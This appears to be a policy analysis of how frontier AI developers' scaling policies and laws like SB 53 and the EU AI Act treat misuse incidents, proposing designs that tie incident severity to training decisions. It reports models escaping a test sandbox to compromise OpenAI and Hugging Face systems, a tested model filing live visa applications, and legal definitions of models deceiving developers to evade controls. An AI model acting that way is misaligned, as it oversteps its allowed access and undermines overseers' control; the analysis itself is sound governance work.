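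OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument, that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Threat reports could supply that evidence if they said how long an operation had used the model before OpenAI detected it. The entry on the "Date Bait" scam, for example, doesn't give a start date.

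Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each catastrophic threat, it must describe what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy does not require a count of misuse cases or an estimate of the harm they caused. Anthropic may include cases as additional evidence, but its scam and propaganda cases would not be relevant because the policy has no threshold for either. Its biology cases could help show what kinds of teams might realistically seek a new weapon, which matters for the second threshold.

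The incident that most clearly changed a scaling policy involved no malicious user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

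On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the breach and to the possibility that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system samples every token (a word or part of one) that a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires about 20% more computing.

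Someone who judges incidents as warnings would want a policy to work this way. The escape revealed a failure of containment that would have been just as important if Hugging Face had lost nothing. But the escape began on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could investigate much of it afterwards. When a scam continues on Telegram and ends with a bank transfer, other people hold most of the evidence.

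In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't finish in time. On 1 September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and four weeks later its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework still in preparation. The guidelines in that document nevertheless change what triggers a safety review. Under the 2025 rules, stronger precautions during development depended on a model reaching or approaching a threshold. OpenAI now believes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and a process for responding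 to and disclosing incidents.

### What happens when rivals are less careful

Anthropic's earlier policies limited the risk from its own models, whatever other companies did. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. If it couldn't put adequate measures in place in time, it would pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

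Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it does not commit to doing alone. Anthropic explained that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving one person's view of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar ones.

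The new policy makes the marginal standard part of Anthropic's decisions, with some restrictions. If industry-wide AI risk is high, Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose risks anyway. In its Risk Report, it must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

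Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It must then have a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. In the second, all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, and it must at least match them. Neither commitment covers the situation that prompted the change, in which several companies, some of them careless, have similar models.

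OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

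The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet once a rival's unguarded model is available, because each developer that relaxes its safeguards can claim that it adds little risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far each developer can relax its safeguards, but this limit is weak if the rival has almost none.

Developers can also pause releases when no threshold or rival forces them to. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

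### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

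A company's definition can differ from the law's. Anthropic handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. OpenAI handles them in its Frontier Governance Framework and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own definition of severe harm, which has a much higher threshold. The governance framework refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but doesn't mention the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts.

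SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The second and third involve death or bodily injury, either because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This last kind creates a legal duty to report a precursor to harm, but only when the precursor involves the model's own behaviour, so the duty would not apply if a criminal used a model to come close to a disaster.

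New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

European law sets a much lower threshold. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one person's death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Act's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, a provider has two days to make a first report of an infrastructure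 disruption and ten days for a death.

A scam that drives a victim to suicide could therefore be reportable in Europe. One that takes someone's savings might be too, depending on what counts as serious harm to property. But a developer can report only what it knows about, and it rarely learns what happened to the victims.

The Code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers must assess, and explicitly includes attempts to influence large populations. OpenAI accepts that this category includes influence operations and election interference. It has set risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but not for manipulation, and it describes its approach as exploratory.

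### Which tests contain a counterfactual

Several of the tests ask what would be possible without the model, but they use different baselines.

| Test | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, given as an example |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | The progress expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest such progress on record |
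| OpenAI's criterion that a harm must be new | Existing tools without frontier AI, such as those of 2021 |
| OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement | What its researchers could do in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation | A world without generative AI |
| SB 53's exclusion for public information | Sources other than foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots |

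None of these baselines is the best competing model available today, so a developer can't argue that its model is below the threshold just because a competitor's model is equally dangerous. SB 53, for example, excludes risk from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form in a textbook, but not from information that only another company's chatbot would provide. Competitors' models affect a developer's decisions later, through the separate rules on marginal risk.

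Other tests require causation but don't specify an alternative for comparison. SB 53 requires a material contribution, similar to the test courts used for the foundry worker's lung disease, and the EU's definition includes harm that a model causes indirectly. Under either, whether a criminal could have used another tool doesn't by itself determine whether an incident counts.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also requires more than a counterfactual comparison. The pace of AI progress must be double both what Anthropic would expect without AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. The pace would be double the counterfactual, but Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this would not meet the threshold, because the most likely future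 would be continued steady progress rather than rapid acceleration.

The developers' comparisons all concern what a model makes possible in general. A company can therefore comply fully with its policy without ever estimating how much its model added to the harm in a particular incident.

### Small incidents with a large total

Nearly all the influence and fraud operations in threat reports fall far below the developers' thresholds and those in American law. At the average loss of $20,700 per complaint to the FBI, a single scam would need about 48,000 victims to reach $1 billion. The dating-app network took perhaps $2 million a year, so 500 such networks would be needed to reach $1 billion in a year.

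Yet the total could easily be that large. Victims reported $17.7 billion in fraud losses to the FBI in 2025. If AI accounted for 6% of those losses, it added more than $1 billion in one year, spread over many separate scams. These scams would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, although a single cyberattack that did the same damage could.

SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so a gang that used one automated system to defraud 50,000 people might argue that it caused 50,000 incidents, while a prosecutor might count only one. Even if the losses were counted together, they would meet the definition only if the model had committed the theft without meaningful human oversight. In most of the scams in threat reports, human staff decide whom to pursue and how much to demand, so these scams would fall outside the definition regardless of size.

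OpenAI's definition of severe harm isn't explicitly limited to single incidents, but it sets a much higher threshold. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $20.9 billion, about a tenth of $200 billion. The criterion that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy also makes it hard to include losses that build up slowly.

The American thresholds count only casualties and money, so an influence operation that changed the result of an election without casualties or financial loss would count as causing no harm. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold and the EU's rules do recognise this kind of harm. But an operation that reaches only its own fake accounts is unlikely to matter under either, and a hundred such operations would probably matter no more than one.

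### Why developers set the lines so high

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also argues that past experience with released models is an important guide to existing risks but a poor guide to new ones, which may require strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. This is a good reason to act on biological weapons before any incident occurs, but it doesn't apply to fraud, where the harm is already happening and a developer could learn a lot by measuring it.

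Anthropic wants its scaling policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than cover every obligation. A practical argument for this is that if a rise in romance scams could stop a training run, the policy would be very costly to apply, and the company might soon start looking for exceptions.

OpenAI argues that monitoring for manipulation after a model's release works better than testing the model beforehand. The evidence on influence operations mostly supports this. A test of persuasiveness can't show whether an operator will find an audience, which seems to be what limits most operations. OpenAI also holds that society has to solve many problems of persuasion, and it supports common standards for labelling the origin of content. However, monitoring catches operations one at a time, and none of these policies sets a yearly total of fraud or manipulation that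 would require stronger safeguards.

Another possible defence of the single-incident rule is that gradual losses give other people time to respond. Banks can block payments, platforms can remove accounts and the police can warn the public, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. That justifies treating a sudden $1 billion loss as more urgent than a slow one. But the victims of a slow loss may never get their money back. The banks and police can also respond in time only if someone is adding up the losses.

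## How incident severity could change a scaling decision

When a developer decides whether to train or release a stronger model, it could ignore past incidents, use them to revise its estimate of the risk, respond to them by fixed rules, or count them against a yearly limit on harm. Two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report show how differently these approaches would work. In the first, a French network of about 70 fake news sites published thousands of articles and found almost no readers. In the second, a group of Chinese-speaking operators used an automated workflow that produced more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month. This comparison assumes that nobody has used the vulnerabilities in an attack and that the developer's own tests had not shown that its model could find them.

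### Leaving the decision to capability tests

The simplest design bases scaling decisions on tests of a model's capabilities, as current policies mostly do, and uses incidents only to guide bans and filters. Tests can give a warning before anyone is hurt, and outsiders can repeat them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of discussions linked to the AI Action Summit, notes that both governments and developers can assess capabilities. This design also doesn't penalize a developer for finding more misuse, because the developer's training plans don't depend on the number of cases.

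Anterola and colleagues propose a test of this kind for hacking. A model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. If it completes the attack even once, its developer would have to strengthen its safeguards. No model had completed the attack before 2026. Two models announced that April did, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under its policy, which led to new safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no rule, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking.

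Even a good test can miss an ability, since a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. The token budget also matters. Increasing it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Murray and colleagues object more broadly that capability is only a source of risk. A test score leaves out who would use the model, against whom, and what defences they would meet. Participants in the summit discussions also found it hard to translate a capability threshold into a level of risk.

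This design works well for the French network, because the developer would ban the accounts and leave its training plans alone. The developer would do the same with the vulnerability hunters, which is a mistake, since they had discovered something the tests missed. An easy remedy is to let the developer reopen the tests in response to an incident, without letting the incident itself decide the result.

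### Updating the risk estimate

A developer could instead start with an estimate of how often serious incidents happen, revise it as cases come in, and delay its next model if the estimate rises too high.

Suppose the developer expects two serious incidents a year but isn't sure. It can express this belief, called a prior, as a gamma distribution, which describes how likely each possible average yearly number of incidents is. A gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a rate of 1 has a mean of 2/1, or two incidents a year. The shape works like the number of incidents already seen and the rate like the number of years of observation, so this prior has the same weight as seeing two incidents in one year.

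The developer then finds five serious incidents in six months. If incidents occur independently, the new mean is:

(shape + incidents found) / (rate + years × share detected)

If the developer detects every serious incident, the estimated rate is (2 + 5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 4.7 a year. If it detects only half, the estimate is (2 + 5) / (1 + 0.25), or 5.6 a year. Both estimates are uncertain. With full detection, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 2.2 and 7.9 a year.

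A more confident prior would change less. A prior with a shape of 20 and a rate of 10 also has a mean of two incidents a year, but the same five incidents would raise the mean only to 2.4.

Suppose the developer has promised to delay its next model once it is 90% sure that the true rate is above three incidents a year. Under the original prior, the five incidents make it 83% sure if it assumes it detects every incident and 91% sure if it assumes it detects half. Whether it has to delay depends on what share of incidents it thinks it detects.

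Changes in use also matter. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that raw incident counts combine how often harm occurs per use, how widely people use the systems, and how likely people are to report incidents. If use had doubled since the developer formed its prior, the five incidents would imply 3.5 a year at the old level of use and seven at the new level. The model would look less dangerous per use than the raw count suggests, but the total harm would be greater.

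Misclassified incidents also distort the estimate. In the worked example, removing one misclassified incident from the five would lower the estimate from 5.6 to 4.8. OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) checks that ranking against a large collection of incidents. The paper's statistical model corrects for errors by the program that labelled the incidents, and the paper gives the example of a category in which only 13% of the labels are right. The model also allows for counts that vary more than counts of independent events would, as the count in the worked example might if one gang were behind all five incidents.

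Incidents are more informative about some parts of a risk model than others. The formula multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm per success. Detected cases give a minimum for the number of attempts, but revising the chance of success also requires data on failures. Suppose an analyst expected 10% of attempts to succeed and gave that estimate the weight of ten earlier attempts. If the GTG-1002 hackers got into four of their roughly 30 targets, the analyst would now expect 12.5%. Revising the harm per success requires records from victims, and a few cases provide little evidence about rare, enormous losses.

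No incident shows what the attackers would have done without the model, so the baseline has to come from elsewhere. Incidents also involve existing models, while a scaling decision concerns a stronger one. Murray and colleagues relied on benchmarks rather than incident reports partly for this reason. They also found the reports too scarce for robust statistics.

This design works best when similar incidents are frequent and someone has measured the detection rate, as could become true of fraud. The French network would correctly add one to the number of attempted influence operations and lower the estimated chance that one succeeds. But a simple count of serious incidents would omit the vulnerability hunters, the more informative case, because they had not harmed anyone. They would affect the estimate only if the risk model divided attacks into steps, so that an analyst could raise the estimated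 probability of finding a new flaw.

### Setting severity levels in advance

A developer could also decide beforehand what it must do at each level of severity. The main advantage is that it then can't wait to see how costly a response would be before deciding whether the incident deserves one.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed set of rules. The rules are meant to determine when an incident needs a response from several countries, but a company could attach its own responses, such as stopping training, to their three outcomes.

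The procedure has eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the system is in scope. Three kinds of event then lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. For other events, the assessor looks for related incidents, grades the harm from negligible to catastrophic, and considers whether it crosses borders or is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses. If the assessor doesn't yet know how much damage is permanent, they assume the worst case that fits the evidence.

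The responses in this table are only illustrations.

| Outcome | What leads to it | Possible effect on scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | One of the three immediate triggers, severe or catastrophic harm, or harm that needs a cross-border response | Delay the next model until outside reviewers accept a fix |
| Alert | A near miss or hazard that may affect other developers or countries | Repeat the relevant capability tests within two weeks |
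| Discard | None of the above | Bans and filters only |

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten documented incidents. GTG-1002 led to escalation. In another incident, researchers obtained 1.5 million access tokens from an AI agent platform's exposed database. This was classed as a near miss and led to an alert.

Under these criteria, the vulnerability hunters' case would trigger an alert, and the developer would then retest its model. That is better than the default response under either previous design. An assessor would probably discard the French network's case for lack of confirmed harm. But the question about harm in two or more countries sets no minimum severity, so an assessor who applied it literally could escalate the case after finding one misled reader in France and another in Canada. A developer adopting these rules should add a minimum severity.

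Aviation rules tie how often a failure may occur to how severe it is. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI developer could similarly tolerate many minor incidents, a few substantial ones and almost no catastrophic ones. However, AI has no agreed equivalent of a flight hour, and counting alone can't establish very low rates. It would take about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a plane met the standard, so manufacturers have to argue from the reliability of its parts. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps of an AI-assisted attack.

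The main weakness of severity levels is that developers rarely know enough about what happened to the victims to assign one. Gomez and colleagues take their severity scale from MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates individual incidents and so misses harm that builds up across many events. They partly correct for this by adding together incidents that share a cause and occur within about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the kind of cause, but this would still miss a scam that recurred every 100 days.

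Companies may also be slow to write such rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10% on incident escalation procedures. The framework described no such procedures, although it mentioned that senior decision-makers were involved throughout.

### Limiting total harm per year

A yearly limit would address the problem of small incidents, because a thousand minor thefts would count as much as one large theft of the same total value. Anterola and colleagues have come closest to calculating such a limit. They estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to the yearly harm from cyberattacks, depending on who could use it. Their results scale with the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, which is uncertain.

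| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading its weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Any customer, over the internet | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
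| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compared these figures with $1 billion a year, an amount taken from California's law, which applies it to a single incident. Under the central estimate, staying below that amount would require safeguards to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

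The calculation for password theft by phishing shows where the large numbers come from. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, and that the model adds 20%, or 16 million. Of these extra attempts, 12% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion. They count only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million from 10% to 12%, the harm would increase by another $16 billion.

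Most of these inputs are illustrative, including the effect of each release condition, and Anterola and colleagues write that the results should not determine release decisions. They also left out the benefits of AI to defenders. If these offset 75% of the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, the central figure for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. They give two estimates of the chance of breaking into a large company, 60% and 8.4%, and using the lower one would reduce the $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm.

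Even that claim doesn't make $1 billion a useful limit. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, almost all of it from common attacks. The limit would therefore have ruled out public access to earlier models too, and a new hacking ability would hardly affect the result.

Anterola and colleagues assume that newcomers using AI succeed in only 1% of attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-defended organisations, which adds about $60 million a year. If the case of the vulnerability hunters persuaded analysts that newcomers could match the 20% success rate of established attackers, the figure would rise to $1.25 billion. That exceeds the limit on its own, but it increases the total for public access by less than 2%. The French network would rightly add almost nothing to any harm total, because it had no readers.

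The figure for internal use is also too reassuring. It accounts for insiders, break-ins and theft of the model, but not for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they compromised Hugging Face. A developer that relied on this figure could conclude that training was safe no matter what the model could do.

Only a yearly total, among these designs, would still reliably detect harm that grows through wider use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is rising much faster than incidents. If so, incidents per use are falling even as total incidents rise. The finding is tentative because it relies on three yearly data points and an index that mixes harm done with misuse that companies stopped. Regulators would also have to decide how to divide the limit among developers. If each of ten developers could add $1 billion in harm a year, the public could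 lose $10 billion a year.

### The incentive to look less hard

If finding incidents can delay a profitable model, a developer has a reason to find fewer of them. Suppose a company must pause after finding five serious incidents in a year, and ten occur. If it detects 60% of them, it finds six and has to pause. If it cuts its investigations team and detects 40%, it finds four and can train its next model, even though the same harm has occurred.

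Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs of an incident, and have the least incentive to report them. Some evidence suggests they could find more. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This shows how much the number of known incidents depends on the search, though it doesn't show that anyone had deliberately avoided looking.

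The Bayesian design can reduce the reward for a poor search, because finding nothing lowers the estimate less when the detection rate is low. Starting again from two expected incidents a year, a developer that detects everything and finds nothing for a year can lower its estimate to 2/(1 + 1), or one a year. A developer that detects only 10% of incidents and finds nothing can lower it only to 2/(1 + 0.1), or about 1.8. This works only if someone else measures the detection rate, for instance by planting accounts that imitate known operations, because a developer could otherwise overstate it.

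GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must keep. Both would make it harder to play down a case. The brief also proposes trial "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports, and a requirement that companies plan how to fix failures, with checks that they carry out those plans. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes that system as mature compared with what exists in healthcare AI and content moderation.

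Protection from punishment may not be enough to get developers to report incidents, because the main burden of a scaling rule is the delay itself. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. None was processed, and Anthropic told the government itself. If each such report delayed training by a month, waiving a fine would do little to encourage the next one.

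A better rule would penalize developers at least as much for poor detection as for finding an incident. For example, a developer that missed most of the planted accounts could face the same delay as one that reported a severe incident, so it would gain nothing by cutting its investigations team. Developers should also be able to end a delay by fixing the problem, so that those who report early can resume sooner.

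### Evidence that would favour one design

Researchers could test the designs on past models. For each release, they would record the capability test results and the serious incidents over the following year. If nearly all the incidents involved abilities that the tests had revealed, developers would have little reason to let incidents affect scaling. If the tests had missed the relevant ability in, say, eight of 20 serious incidents, developers should at least have to retest after an incident.

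The case for updating a risk model depends on whether the updates improve its predictions. To find out, two teams could forecast the number and cost of incidents over the next six months, one using only test scores and the other also using past incidents. Murray and colleagues suggest a similar check for risk models in general. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and real losses don't change, someone should review the model. The check would need to allow for improved defences, which could keep losses steady even if the model was right about attackers.

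Severity levels would be more attractive if independent assessors, using only what a developer knew in the first few days, usually chose the same level and didn't have to change it later. If they often disagreed about whether an incident was substantial or severe, a rule that delayed training only for severe incidents would lead mostly to disputes about how to classify them.

A yearly limit needs evidence about many small losses from sources such as insurance claims, surveys of victims and audits of how well vetting keeps criminals out. It would be the strongest design if that evidence showed that most of the harm AI adds comes from incidents too small to trigger any other rule, and if the estimates were precise enough to distinguish one model from the next.

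Whichever design a company chose, an outside auditor could use planted accounts to measure the company's detection rate before the rule took effect and again a year later. If the rate fell from 60% to 40% on the same kind of planted accounts, that would suggest the rule had made the company search less hard for misuse.
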